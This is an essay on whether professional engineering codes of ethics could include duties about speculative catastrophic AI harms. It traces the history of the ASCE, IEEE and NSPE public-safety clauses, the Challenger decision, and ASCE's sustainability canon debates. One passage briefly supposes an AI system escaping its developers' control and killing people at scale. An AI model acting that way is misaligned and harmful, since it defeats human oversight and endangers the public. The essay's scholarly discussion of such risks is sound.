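# Can professional engineering codes include duties about speculative catastrophic AI harms?

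## What is an engineering code of ethics, and why would anyone look to one for AI risk?

An engineering code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of how its members must or should act toward the public, their clients and employers, and one another. American engineers began adopting codes shortly before the First World War. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers approved one in March 1912, and by 1915 every major engineering organisation in the country had one, as Luegenbiehl and Davis recount in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992). Those early codes dealt mainly with clients, employers and fellow engineers. Modern codes generally put public safety first, and some also cover the environment and future generations.

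A duty about catastrophic AI harm would be a further step. Such harm is death, injury or damage on a very large scale, caused by an AI system or by people using one. Experts disagree about how likely it is. Whether a code could include such a duty depends partly on what codes are and why they bind anyone, and philosophers and engineers have argued about both.

### What a code contains

Codes can have several levels. Canons are broad principles, rules are provisions that a professional body can enforce through discipline, and guidance explains how to apply either.

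The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) used to have seven canons, which its general counsel, Tara Hoke, discussed in a 2008 guide. Under one of them, engineers "shall perform services only in areas of their competence". More concretely, the guidance under that canon barred engineers from putting a professional seal on a plan unless they had supervised its preparation or review. Hoke noted that licensing laws in many American states are considerably stricter on this point, so a civil engineer could comply with the society's rule and still break the law.

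ASCE dropped the canons from its *Code of Ethics* in 2020 because engineers often could not tell which of two conflicting canons took precedence (ASCE, 2020). The code now lists responsibilities to five groups of stakeholders in order of priority, starting with society, and ranks protecting the health, safety and welfare of the public above everything else.

Other bodies structure their codes differently. The World Federation of Engineering Organizations issued a model code in October 2023 for its member societies to adapt. It has twelve short provisions, followed by pages of guidelines. One provision is to enhance the quality of life, and the guideline under it is to aim for outcomes that let future life enjoy the same health, safety and environment as people have now. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) has five principles and a closing note that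 they are "not rules or simple measures for decision making". The codes of individual institutions cover conduct in detail.

The philosopher Michael Davis, co-author of the 1992 text, doubts that rules and guidelines differ deeply. He argues in the encyclopedia entry *Codes of Ethics* that every rule needs interpretation and that guidelines often have the same mandatory wording as rules. This is a fair point about conscience, but it is less helpful to a disciplinary panel, which has to decide whether a given sentence is a rule that a member can violate.

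A short code is easier to remember and, as Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, easier to get approved, because general wording hides disagreement about details. A long code gives more guidance and makes engineers more likely to discover their disagreements before they cause problems. A one-line clause on AI catastrophe might therefore pass easily even if engineers disagree about what it requires.

### Societies, registers and licences

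Behind the codes stand three legal arrangements, and they differ in what a member can lose.

A voluntary society can do little more to a member than expel them. ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, dates from 1852. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, was already the largest engineering organisation in the United States in the early 1990s, with over 300,000 members. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, is for people who work in computing. Davis (2014) points out in *Professional Ethics without Moral Theory* that the ACM code binds only ACM members, even though the code's title includes the word "professional". Davis would call it an organisational code. A professional code in the strict sense covers everyone in the occupation. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers, for example, wrote its code for all civil engineers, whether or not they belong to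 the society. Institutional codes cover anyone taking part in some activity. The "Ten Commandments of Computer Ethics", for instance, are for anybody who uses a computer.

A professional register is a list of people entitled to a title. Someone removed from it loses the title but not usually the right to work. The UK Engineering Council, which regulates the profession under a Royal Charter, keeps the British register. It listed 211,574 people at the end of 2025, 78% of them Chartered Engineers, according to the Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*. Only registrants may use that title and related ones, according to External Works' trade directory entry *Engineering Council*. The council licenses 40 professional institutions to assess candidates rather than assessing them itself. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), the British professional body for civil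 engineers, presents the five national principles to its members in *Ethical principles for the engineering profession*.

A licence is legal permission to practise, which state boards in the United States and provincial boards in Canada can grant and withdraw. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States, and its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the NSPE code applies to cases that members send in. Luegenbiehl and Davis regard the NSPE code as at least potentially enforceable in a way that other engineering codes are not, because of its link to licensing. But it could be enforced only against licensed engineers, and most American engineers are not licensed.

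In practice, they add, societies rarely enforce their codes. An engineer who breaks one is unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured, and usually risks little more than the disapproval of colleagues who know. This leaves open why engineers would feel bound by a code.

### Robert Lund and the case for a convention

Davis's answer starts with Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, Lund had to decide overnight about the launch of the shuttle Challenger, due the next morning in near-freezing weather. The O-rings that sealed the joints between the boosters' segments had tended to erode on earlier flights, worst of all on the coldest launch. Thiokol had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C), so its engineers had to extrapolate. They unanimously recommended against launching. Lund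 agreed, and his boss, Jerald Mason, told the Space Center about the recommendation.

The Space Center wanted to launch but would not without Thiokol's approval, and it urged Mason to reconsider. Mason reviewed the evidence again and decided that the O-rings should hold. Lund still objected. According to the version of Davis's account reprinted in the textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, Mason then apparently told him to swap his engineering hat for a management one. Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

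Ordinary morality alone doesn't explain what was wrong with Lund thinking like a manager, because it lets people weigh their own interests against small risks to others. A parent who drives a child to school instead of using the bus slightly raises the chance that someone dies on the road, and nobody objects. If Lund had a stricter duty than that parent, it must have come from something other than ordinary morality.

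Luegenbiehl and Davis see problems with two common explanations of professional codes before giving their own. The first is that engineers adopted codes because they wanted to be like lawyers, whose American Bar Association had adopted one in 1908. But the engineers didn't copy the lawyers' licensing or enforcement, and they modelled their early codes on that of the British civil engineers. The second is that codes are part of a bargain with society, in which a profession accepts restraints in return for income and prestige. This doesn't explain why the early codes spent so much space on how engineers should treat each other, which the public hardly cared about.

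Their own explanation is that a code is a convention among the professionals themselves. They ask the reader to imagine engineering without one. Most days would be no different, but occasionally an employer would want something profitable that put people at risk. An engineer could object only on personal grounds, and the employer could treat those qualms as that employee's defect and hire someone without them. The engineer would lose the job and the dangerous work would go ahead. If putting public safety first is part of being an engineer, the replacement will refuse too, and the employer gains nothing by switching. Each engineer therefore has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to want the others to follow the rule.

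Luegenbiehl and Davis call this a "contract between professionals", though nobody signs it and it would have bound Lund even if he had never joined a society. The obligation rests on fairness. An engineer who claims the title benefits from the trust and backing that other engineers' restraint has earned, and cheats them by dropping that restraint when it becomes hard to keep. Lund had no principled reason to exempt himself, even if Mason had argued that jobs and the company's future were at stake and that a sensible engineer knows when to bend. The rule is meant to hold against exactly that kind of pressure, so Lund could not accept that excuse from engineers in general.

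Judith Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, finds the same mechanism in advertising. A professional who alone gives up a profitable kind of advertisement loses business to competitors, but if a rule makes everyone give it up, no one is at a disadvantage. She thinks compliance only has to be above some threshold, not complete.

Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that the argument works only if engineers generally do behave this way. If they did not, the code would have no force in practice, and Lund would have had no professional reason to obey it. As evidence that engineers did follow the practice, they cite the vote of Lund's own engineers against the launch. This evidence seems weak because it comes from one meeting, at a company that approved the launch a few hours later.

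The condition matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, refuses to work on a system that looks dangerous. Without a shared rule, that researcher is like the engineer in the thought experiment, and the company can find someone else. A convention would be worth having, but a society cannot create one just by printing a clause, least of all among people who have never joined.

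The codes of the time would not have settled Lund's technical question either. The NSPE code defined safety partly as conformity to accepted standards, and this use of O-rings was so new that none existed. The word "public" was also unclear. If it meant everyone more or less equally, hardly anything would count as a danger to the public, and if it meant anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane or a tunnel. Luegenbiehl and Davis reject both readings. A global AI disaster would endanger the public on either reading, so this ambiguity is less of a problem for AI than it was in the case of the seven astronauts, and the missing standards are a bigger problem.

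### Ladd's objection

The philosopher John Ladd called the search for a code of professional ethics a confusion in the title of a 1980 essay. He thought ethics presumes autonomous people who decide for themselves what is right. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, he wrote that to impose principles on others "in the guise of ethics contradicts the notion of ethics itself". A society can vote for rules and punish people who break them, but on Ladd's view those rules are something like law rather than ethics.

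Davis, who lists the essay as a classic challenge to the very idea of a code, replies that "ethics" has more than one meaning. The relevant sense is special, morally permissible standards that apply to members of a group because they are members. Such standards bind people much as the rules of a game bind those who choose to play. Nobody has to claim to be an engineer, but anyone who does, and takes the benefits, owes the other engineers compliance. This limits autonomy no more than a promise does. Following a rule also doesn't mean submitting mindlessly, since somebody always has to interpret it.

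Lichtenberg suggests that if the word "ethics" is the trouble, the document can be called a code of conduct without losing anything important. Laws against murder restrict autonomy, as codes do, and nobody minds, because with murder the behaviour matters more than the motive. She adds that a member who thinks a provision is wrong can refuse to comply and say so publicly.

Together, these replies seem enough to defend codes in general, but they help less with a duty about AI catastrophe. Davis's defence rests on voluntary participation, and he warns that using a code to justify discipline or legal liability risks turning it into something like law. His argument would therefore give less support to an AI duty as that duty became more enforceable.

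Davis thinks the most important use of a code is to set standards where experience has shown that common sense is not adequate. Lichtenberg similarly values a code as the accumulated experience of many people. Nobody has that kind of experience of an event that has never happened. Lichtenberg also shows why vague wording doesn't solve the problem. The American Medical Association once condemned "sexual misconduct" without defining it, which let each doctor assume that the term referred to somebody else. A later version stated that sexual contact during a physician-patient relationship counts as misconduct. A clause against "catastrophic AI harm" that didn't define the term would have the same weakness as the earlier wording.

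### Catastrophic, speculative and long-horizon harm

People who argue about AI risk often treat three different properties of a harm as one. A harm is catastrophic if it involves death, injury or damage on a very large scale, as when a dam fails above a city. It is speculative if it has no close precedent and experts cannot agree on its probability or measure it well. For example, one untested theory might suggest that a new paint additive could give some people a mild rash. A harm is long-horizon if it occurs many years after the decision that caused it, as when waste leaks from a buried drum into a well eighty years later.

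None of these implies the others. The dam failure is catastrophic but not speculative, because dams have failed before, and engineers can study how, estimate how far the water would spread, and design to standards that earlier failures helped shape. The rash is speculative but would not be a catastrophe, and an engineer could reasonably deal with it by running a test.

The same goes for AI. If faulty AI software opened the gates of that dam at the wrong moment, the harm would be catastrophic but not especially speculative, and an engineer's existing duty to protect the public would cover it without a new clause. The difficult case is a harm that is both catastrophic and speculative, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and kills people in very large numbers. Such a harm may also be long-horizon, if the decisive choices come years before the damage.

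A professional code is still worth looking to for that case. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* observes that people crossing a bridge cannot check the structure themselves and have to trust the engineers who can. People who live with AI systems depend on the builders in the same way. Codes have also begun to address new technologies, including AI. ASCE members must now consider the "capabilities, limitations, and implications of current and emerging technologies" in their work. According to ASCE (2020), the society adopted this provision with rapid advances in AI in mind. The British principles mention AI explicitly and include proportionate precaution, which means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before there is firm proof that it will happen.

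But engineers developed their duty to the public around things like bridges and boilers, which had failed often enough for the profession to learn what precautions a careful engineer takes. Can such a duty cover an AI catastrophe that has no precedent and whose likelihood experts dispute?

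## How did public safety come to rank above the client?

American civil engineers rejected a duty to put public safety first almost a century before they adopted one. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of ASCE, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to continue work when their employers overruled them "in matters involving serious risk to property and life". The board rejected it, resolving that it was "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members" about their private professional duties. Hoke explains that most of the society's leaders at the time saw professional conduct as a matter of personal honour. They believed that no respectable engineer would put business considerations above concern for the public, so they considered the resolution unnecessary, if not insulting.

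Most later codes had to address Leverich's problem, and how they did so is a good guide to how highly engineers really ranked public safety.

### The first codes

The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE) made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". Its section on the public was mostly about information. Engineers were to help people understand engineering, discourage exaggerated claims, and keep technical arguments out of the newspapers.

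Elsewhere, the code required engineers to make "every effort to remedy dangerous defects" in apparatus or structures and to bring them to the attention of the client or employer. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* lists disclosing factors that might endanger the public among the subjects of the 1912 code, but engineers had to warn only the client or employer. The code addressed Leverich's problem by stating that an engineer in charge should not let non-technical people overrule engineering judgments, but it gave no advice about what to do if they did.

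Davis (2001), in *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics*, calls it a myth that the earliest codes put loyalty to the client or employer ahead of the public interest. The 1912 text gives Davis's view some support. Engineers had to leave an enterprise that turned out to be "of questionable character", and the duty to remedy dangerous defects had no exception for clients who objected. But "first professional obligation" is hard to read as anything other than a ranking. Luegenbiehl and Davis had quoted that clause in 1992 to illustrate the complaint that the early codes were too concerned with employers and fellow engineers.

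ASCE's code of 1914 was much shorter and did not mention the public at all. Its six prohibitions barred members from acting as anything but faithful agents of their clients, maliciously injuring another engineer's reputation, taking over a job another engineer had nearly secured, undercutting another engineer's fees, reviewing another engineer's work without their knowledge, and advertising in self-praising language. According to *New Look at the Code of Ethics* (2009), the code was virtually a copy of the one the Institution of Civil Engineers in London had adopted in 1912.

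The drafters thought, as the board had in 1877, that concern for the public was inherent in engineering and did not need stating. Hoke illustrates what this left out with a case in which a manufacturer hires an engineer to check its waste disposal. She finds that the company is breaking the law and tells it so. The company reminds her that she signed a confidentiality agreement. She suspects that it will do nothing and that the public may suffer, but she keeps quiet. Hoke thinks her silence might have been acceptable under the 1914 code, whose only relevant requirement was faithfulness to the client. By 2014 it would have been a violation.

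### From "due regard" to "paramount"

The modern ranking was in print by 1924. The American Association of Engineers, which was meant to include engineers of every kind, adopted the principle that an engineer's duty to the public welfare was "paramount to all other obligations". Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that none of the early attempts at a common code, including this one, achieved much. But the wording was available to ASCE long before the 1970s.

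The next big attempt came from the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), which coordinated the technical societies, and it was partly motivated by status. In *The ECPD proposed canons of ethics*, Dugald Jackson of MIT (1944) observed that people often denied that engineering was a profession because its major societies could not agree on a code, whereas the lawyers had one. Hoke gives a similar reason for ASCE's decision to start drafting in 1913. The evidence that engineers were imitating other professions is therefore stronger than Luegenbiehl and Davis allow, although imitation doesn't explain what the engineers chose to write.

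A joint committee finished the ECPD's 28 canons in 1946. All eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to them in 1947, and 82 national, state and local bodies had accepted at least a large part of them by 1955. The fourth canon required an engineer to have "due regard" for the safety of the public and of employees whom the work might affect. *Canons of Ethics for Engineers* (Ludwigson, 2025), a training course for working engineers, treats this as a step towards acknowledging a primary responsibility to the public. It was, but "due regard" only required engineers to take safety into account, not to rank it above the client's interests, such as the budget.

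The other canons did not settle whether public safety came before the client. If a non-technical authority overruled an engineer responsible for the technical adequacy of the work, the engineer had to "present clearly the consequences to be expected". A separate canon barred disclosing anything about a client's business without consent. Read literally, the two canons required the engineer to warn the client and tell no one else. The Institute of Transportation Engineers still used the softer wording, "due regard", in a code last updated in 2017, according to *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019* (2019) from NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards.

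NSPE, the society for licensed engineers, went further than ASCE and did so earlier. It approved the ECPD canons in 1946, though it did not belong to the ECPD. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records that the board added 15 rules of ethical conduct in 1952 and a set of Rules of Professional Conduct in 1957, then replaced the canons and rules with a single code in July 1964. In June 1954, NSPE adopted a pledge in which engineers promised to place "the public welfare above all other considerations". The Rules of Professional Conduct also made this an obligation, with one rule stating that an engineer "will regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount".

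NSPE (2026) says the move from canons to a unified code came from a growing recognition that ethical duties had to be precise enough to guide practice. The society had set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954.

One early opinion shows what the ranking changed. It applies the Rules of Professional Conduct, so it must date from between 1957 and 1964. In the case, a manufacturer has a contract to develop an automated mass transit system. The assembly fails its final tests, and the engineer in charge reports this. His superiors tell him they will ship the equipment anyway to meet the contract, without telling the client about the failure, and they do so over his objection.

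NSPE concluded that he had to do more. He had done what the canon on overruled engineers required, and the canons on faithfulness and confidentiality seemed to forbid going further. But where provisions conflicted, those on public safety, health or welfare had to "take precedence over all other considerations". He should therefore exhaust every appeal inside the company, tell his employer what he intended to do, and then inform the client and the responsible authorities. The case would have been hard under the canons alone, but the paramountcy rule made it fairly easy, at least once a failed test had established the danger.

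### What pushed ASCE to change

In the early 1970s, ASCE was still using its 1914 code, with four later additions about competition for work. The US Department of Justice advised the society that its ban on competing on price broke antitrust law. ASCE agreed to remove the ban, and its board then appointed a task committee to review the society's ethical standards. A standing committee on professional practice began its own review.

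According to Hoke, the two committees faulted the existing code for dealing mostly with consulting engineers, listing only what members must not do, and not mentioning the public welfare, which the committee members thought was an engineer's primary concern. They borrowed from a new ECPD draft and cut its 14 canons to seven. The first canon required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and applied "in the performance of their professional duties". The board endorsed the canons in principle in April 1975 and formally approved the new code on 25 September 1976.

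By then outside pressure had grown. In 1975 the Justice Department said it intended to sue over three more provisions, and Arizona's attorney general objected to four. A series of scandals had also damaged public confidence. In the worst, Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned over a grand jury investigation into kickbacks connected with an engineering contract. Many engineers wanted ASCE to respond with a stronger code.

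The safety clause was the engineers' own idea, and other engineers had been using similar words since 1924. None of the outside pressure that Hoke describes was about safety. The government lawyers objected to restraints on competition, and the Agnew scandal was about corruption. ASCE could have satisfied the lawyers by deleting the offending articles and answered the scandal with a rule against bribery, though it did not write "zero tolerance for bribery, fraud, and corruption" into its canons until 2006.

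But outsiders do seem to have prompted the change. ASCE's leaders had gone six decades without adopting such a clause, and the review that produced it began only after the Justice Department had intervened. ASCE may also have needed something to put in its code because it was about to lose its rules on fees and bidding, and chosen public service because it looked good. Hoke's account neither supports this nor rules it out, though as ASCE's general counsel, Hoke may be unlikely to raise it.

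The strongest objection inside ASCE came from the committee that handled discipline. It complained in April 1976 that the new code had too many ambiguous phrases that would be "difficult to enforce", and that the society could not have investigated some of its past and current cases under the new canons. The old prohibitions were narrow, but everyone could tell whether a member had broken one. The board changed one canon, which had told engineers to associate only with reputable people, and otherwise accepted the broader code, though it was harder to enforce.

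### How IEEE's wording moved

Electrical engineers' codes developed differently. The AIEE incorporated the ECPD canons in 1950 and merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers in 1963 to form IEEE. The push for change came from IEEE's members. In 1972 more than 80 percent of them voted to add professional activities to its constitution, which led to a modernised code in 1974, according to IEEE Spectrum. IEEE's commitment was soon tested too, when three engineers sued San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit for dismissing them after they reported safety problems.

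The code that IEEE approved in February 1979 required members to protect public safety, health and welfare and to "speak out against abuses" in these areas. It did not use the word "paramount", but it required members to be faithful agents of clients and employers only so far as this was consistent with the rest of the code, and it put no such limit on the duty to protect the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis think this is a plausible account of what "paramount" means. In this sense, the word means that the client's interests give way when the two duties conflict, not that no one may ever be put at risk.

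In 1990 IEEE cut its code to ten principles. According to IEEE, the first made members responsible for keeping their decisions "consistent with the safety, health and welfare of the public". It also required them to reveal without delay anything that might put people or the environment in danger. The wording about decisions sounds weaker than the 1979 version, and the new code dropped the phrase "speak out". But it also dropped the faithful-agent duty, so fewer duties competed with public safety.

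By June 2020 the first provision of the IEEE code required members to "hold paramount" public safety, health and welfare, and it kept the duty to disclose dangers promptly. Neither version specifies whom to tell. A few months later ASCE dropped "hold paramount" after using it for more than 40 years. According to Hoke (2021), the drafting committee thought that few engineers would use the phrase outside the code. The committee also wanted to describe an action, and the phrase seemed to be about an engineer's state of mind. The ASCE clause now reads: "Engineers first and foremost, protect the health, safety, and welfare of the public." Hoke maintains that the obligation has not changed.

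### Taking the clause apart

Davis (1998) points out in *Engineering and ethics* that many questions in engineering ethics are about how to interpret "public", "safety" and "paramount". "Welfare" and "professional duties" also need some attention.

Luegenbiehl and Davis propose that "the public" means people who are vulnerable to an engineer's power because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. They reject "everyone" and "anyone" as readings of the term. On their definition, the same person can be a member of the public for one danger and not for another. The Challenger astronauts, for example, were members of the public with respect to the O-rings, which nobody had told them about, but not with respect to the ice on the boosters, because they knew about it and could have refused to fly.

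On this reading, Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who reversed his objection to the launch, had two acceptable options. He could refuse to approve it, or he could insist that somebody brief the astronauts and let them decide, because people who give informed consent no longer count as part of the public. The second option works for seven astronauts, but it could hardly work for an AI catastrophe that endangered most of the world's population, because nobody could brief everyone and many would say no.

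"Welfare" extends the duty beyond injury and disease. In the 2020 revision, ASCE's drafters initially omitted the word and had engineers "advance the safety and health of the public". Some reviewers liked the ambition, but others called the wording imprecise and "mealy-mouthed", and argued that no one could measure whether an engineer had succeeded in advancing public health. The committee replaced "advance" with "protect", as some reviewers had suggested. It also restored "welfare", because engineers have to consider important benefits to individuals and communities that are not directly related to health or safety.

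That makes the clause broad, but Hoke's example of a violation is a weak test of the word "welfare". In it, an engineer arranges for nearly 100 falsified water-testing reports to be submitted over ten months. The fraud and possible contamination of drinking water are enough to condemn this without a theory of welfare. A complaint based on welfare alone, with no fraud and no threat to health, would test the word better.

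The phrase "in the performance of their professional duties", by contrast, limits the duty to an engineer's own professional work. A bridge designer who reads an alarming article about AI has no obligation under it to act, but an engineer who is testing the AI system in question might. ASCE's canon had this phrase from the beginning, and it was still there in ASCE's last canon-based code, dated July 2017. The 2020 clause omits the phrase, but the preamble still refers to protecting the public "through the practice of Civil Engineering", so the practical difference may be small.

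Some guidance has covered more than an engineer's own projects. The ECPD canons of 1946 required engineers to report dangerous conditions on other people's work to those responsible for it. Guidelines for the ECPD's 1977 code went further and told engineers to inform "the proper authority" if they observed conditions they believed would endanger the public.

### What to do when a client overrules the engineer

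Under ASCE's 2017 code, an engineer could approve or seal only design documents that were safe for the public and met accepted engineering standards. If a client or employer overruled the engineer's judgment and endangered the public, the engineer had to inform that client or employer of the possible consequences. An engineer who had reason to believe another person or firm might be violating the first canon had to report this to the proper authority in writing and cooperate with any request for further information.

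Under the 1977 ECPD guidelines, an overruled engineer had to inform the client or employer and also notify another proper authority "as may be appropriate". ASCE's guideline on being overruled mentioned only the client or employer. The engineer had to conclude that somebody was violating the canon before notifying an authority, and that is a more serious accusation than calling a decision dangerous.

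ASCE's current code, from 2020, keeps that structure. Engineers must tell clients and employers about risks in good time. If their judgment is overruled where the public may be in danger, they must present the consequences "clearly and promptly". They must report "misconduct" to the appropriate authorities when necessary to protect the public. They must also keep proprietary information confidential, but duties to society take priority over this duty to clients and employers.

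The code does not define misconduct, so it is unclear whether the term covers a dangerous decision that breaks no law or rule. An engineer could argue that protecting the public comes before everything else and requires a report either way, but a cautious engineer might reasonably want something more explicit before going to a regulator. This matters for AI because a developer could, without breaking any rule, release a system that its own engineers consider dangerous.

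The NSPE code is more direct. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", even without a finding of misconduct. The code's confidentiality rule exempts disclosures that the code authorises or requires.

The trigger has narrowed over time, however. In the 1987 version, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, a danger to the public's "safety, health, property or welfare" was enough. The present rule mentions only life and property, even though the sentence above it still makes welfare paramount. The rule on approving documents has also changed. In 1987 documents had to be safe and conform to accepted standards, but now they need only conform to applicable standards. The two requirements are probably equivalent where good standards exist, but they may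 not be for a new technology. The 1987 code also required engineers to notify the authorities and withdraw from the project if a client insisted on unsafe plans, which is close to what Leverich had wanted 110 years earlier.

### Why ASCE took so long

ASCE first stated a duty to the public 62 years after adopting its first code and 99 years after Leverich's resolution. Engineers knew of the dangers long before then, so ignorance cannot explain the delay. They were already helping to shape safety rules for steam engines and lifts in the nineteenth century, and in 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed, mainly because of design flaws, and killed 75 people. Ludwigson links that disaster to the Canadian ritual in which new engineers take an oath and receive an iron ring. ASCE adopted its first code seven years after the collapse, and its six articles covered clients, fees and advertising.

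ASCE held back because it believed honourable engineers did not need to be told their duties. It did not have to settle a dispute about probabilities before it could act. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a duty about AI, because it suggests that professional bodies can change their minds about what belongs in a code without new discoveries about risk.

Less encouragingly, ASCE stated the duty only after the harms had been familiar for generations. The clause names no hazard, so it can cover new ones. But the cases that show what it requires all involve something an engineer could show an employer or a regulator: a failed final test, a falsified report, or a violation of a waste-disposal law. An engineer who fears a catastrophe from an AI system that has passed all its tests and broken no law has no such evidence.

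## What happened when engineers tried to write the environment and future generations into their codes?

After a dispute that ran from 1976 to 1996, ASCE turned a recommendation about the environment into a requirement, but it only required members to try. The dispute concerned harms that rarely show up as a failed test or a falsified report. For example, an aquifer may run dry decades after the engineers who tapped it have retired. Such harms are mostly long-term rather than speculative, so the dispute is an imperfect guide to AI. But ASCE's members objected on grounds of vagueness, competence, liability and duty to clients, and these objections would all apply at least as strongly to a clause on catastrophic AI harm.

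### From a guideline to canon 8

The 1976 code, which first made public safety paramount for civil engineers, also included a guideline, paragraph (f) under canon 1, that "Engineers should be committed to improving the environment to enhance the quality of life." According to Hoke, the drafters saw care for the environment as part of protecting the public's health, safety and welfare. Many members thought the guideline was too weak. Congress had recently passed laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species, and these members wanted the code to make the commitment in paragraph (f) mandatory.

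The choice of verb can decide whether a professional body may discipline anyone. The American Society of Landscape Architects (ASLA) explains in its *Code of Professional Ethics* that members may face a complaint for breaking its rules, which use "shall", but not for breaking its ethical standards, which use "should". ASCE did not explain the verbs in its code, but its members argued over them as if the same distinction applied.

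ASCE's Environmental Impact Analysis Research Council began work on a mandatory text almost immediately. By October 1981 members were presenting papers on an eighth canon at the society's national convention. Nelson (1983), in *An Eighth Canon for the Practitioner*, defended an early version under which engineers "shall recognize the wise use and conservation" of cultural heritage, the natural environment and natural resources. This was an odd duty, since engineers could recognise wise use and conservation without practising either.

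The council's 1984 version was much stronger. *A Proposed Eighth Fundamental Canon for the ASCE Code of Ethics* (1984) sets out the canon, which would have required engineers to "husband the world's resources", along with the natural and cultural environment, on behalf of "present and future generations". The council wanted ASCE to have an unequivocal position that matched public values and the law.

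Nine guidelines supported the canon. They required engineers to know about environmental issues, to determine and disclose any harmful environmental effects of their projects, and to support efforts to preserve places of archaeological, geological or biological significance. Disclosure was probably the most enforceable of these duties, because a panel can check whether an engineer reported a known effect much more easily than whether the engineer husbanded the world's resources.

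### Why the first canon 8 stalled

Supporters said the canon stated what good civil engineers already did. They also hoped it would correct any impression that the profession favoured unchecked development. Other members objected at once.

Some critics agreed that good engineering includes looking after resources, but thought it wrong to place an abstract concept of conservation above the engineer's duty to clients and the profession's goal of technological progress. The objection about clients came too late, because the 1976 code had already put public safety first. The objection about abstraction was better. An engineer who rejects an unsafe beam can explain what is wrong with it and specify a stronger one. But nearly every large project uses up resources and disturbs land, so people could have cited an unqualified duty to conserve both against almost anything civil engineers build. The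 canon gave no way to decide how much use or disturbance was acceptable.

Many members also feared that the canon would lead to lawsuits. A year earlier, Nelson, who managed environmental quality at Utah International, had argued that it would define the engineer's standard of practice and "preclude litigation". Both predictions depend on courts treating the code as evidence of the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would do in the same situation. A precise canon would then protect engineers who followed it and expose the others to liability, while a vague one would give plaintiffs room to argue and leave careful engineers without a reliable way to comply. The 1984 canon was vague, so the critics seem to have had the stronger argument, and supporters had weakened their case by calling it the existing standard of practice.

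A third group supported environmental ethics but considered the canon redundant because paragraph (f) and an ASCE policy on "assuring a desirable quality of life" already covered the subject. This was the weakest of the 1984 objections, since paragraph (f) was only a recommendation and did not mention future generations. The objection also conflicts with the fear of lawsuits, because a canon that added nothing would be unlikely to create new liability. However, different members may have held the two views, and both counted as opposition.

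ASCE's Professional Activities Committee voted against recommending the canon to the board, and the initiative stalled for a decade.

### The second attempt

The term "sustainable development", which became popular in the late 1980s, meant balancing the present population's need to use natural resources against the need to preserve finite ones for later generations. In 1994 the Professional Activities Committee used the idea to draft another canon 8, which would have required engineers' services to "help sustain the world's resources", serve long-term human needs and protect both nature and culture. This was easier to accept than the 1984 text because engineers had only to help sustain resources, and human needs could now be balanced against preservation. The committee sent the draft to members in February 1995, and they objected again.

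Some ASCE members called the popular definition of sustainable development murky and doubted that any engineer could understand the concept well enough to comply with a canon about it. They raised vagueness and incompetence together, but these are different problems. A society can fix a vague term by defining it, but a bridge designer still will not know what people will need in a hundred years. Both complaints were sound, since ASCE's own canon 2 barred engineers from working outside their competence. They do not rule out narrower duties, because an engineer who cannot forecast the state of a river can still commission a study from someone qualified and pass on the results.

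Other members complained that sustainability was taking work away from the profession, because infrastructure projects around the country were "drying up" over vague concerns. If so, this was happening without any canon on sustainability, and a profession that had promised to put the public first could not easily reject a duty because it reduced business. The complaint was fair in one respect, since cancelling a useful project also harms people. A town that goes without a new water main is worse off, and a duty of caution should account for that.

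At least one ASCE district objected because the term had come up in media debates about birth control and abortion, and the district did not want the society to appear to take a position on either. This was a reasonable worry for a voluntary society whose members disagree about politics, though it has no bearing on whether engineers should conserve resources. A clause on AI catastrophe could face the same difficulty if members associated its wording with one side of the dispute over AI regulation.

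Several members repeated that paragraph (f) was enough. After tallying the responses, the committee again voted against recommending canon 8.

In July 2017, ASCE's board voted unanimously to add an eighth canon on a different subject, treating all persons fairly, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Board Adopts New Canon for ASCE Code of Ethics*. The society therefore had no lasting objection to adding canons. Attitudes had changed by then, but the new duty was also easier to understand, because engineers can usually tell whether they are discriminating against a colleague.

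### How the 1996 amendment met the objections

The committee rejected its own canon 8 and proposed adding the idea to canon 1 instead. The revised canon would require engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount and to "strive to comply with the principles of sustainable development". ASCE announced the change in April 1996 and the board approved it that November. Hoke (2008) attributes the placement to a belief that protecting public welfare also requires engineers to consider ecological and environmental factors.

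Engineers only had to "strive", so one who tried and failed had still complied. This made the objections about clients, liability and competence much weaker. The new guidelines also left the decision with the client. If a client ignored the engineer's advice on sustainable development, the engineer only had to explain the possible consequences.

The board addressed the vagueness by defining sustainable development as "the challenge of meeting human needs" for things such as energy, food, transport, shelter and waste management, while protecting environmental quality and the resources essential for future development. The list kept the term close to engineering, which probably helped with the worry about abortion politics. The definition was much less helpful to engineers who wanted to know what to do, because members had to strive to comply with "principles" that neither the canon nor the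 definition listed.

Putting the words in canon 1 also brought them under engineers' duty to report violations. In 2017, ASCE's code required engineers to report violations of "any of the provisions of Canon 1" in writing to the proper authority. Read literally, this covered a property developer who was not striving hard enough to be sustainable, though probably no authority would have known how to handle such a report.

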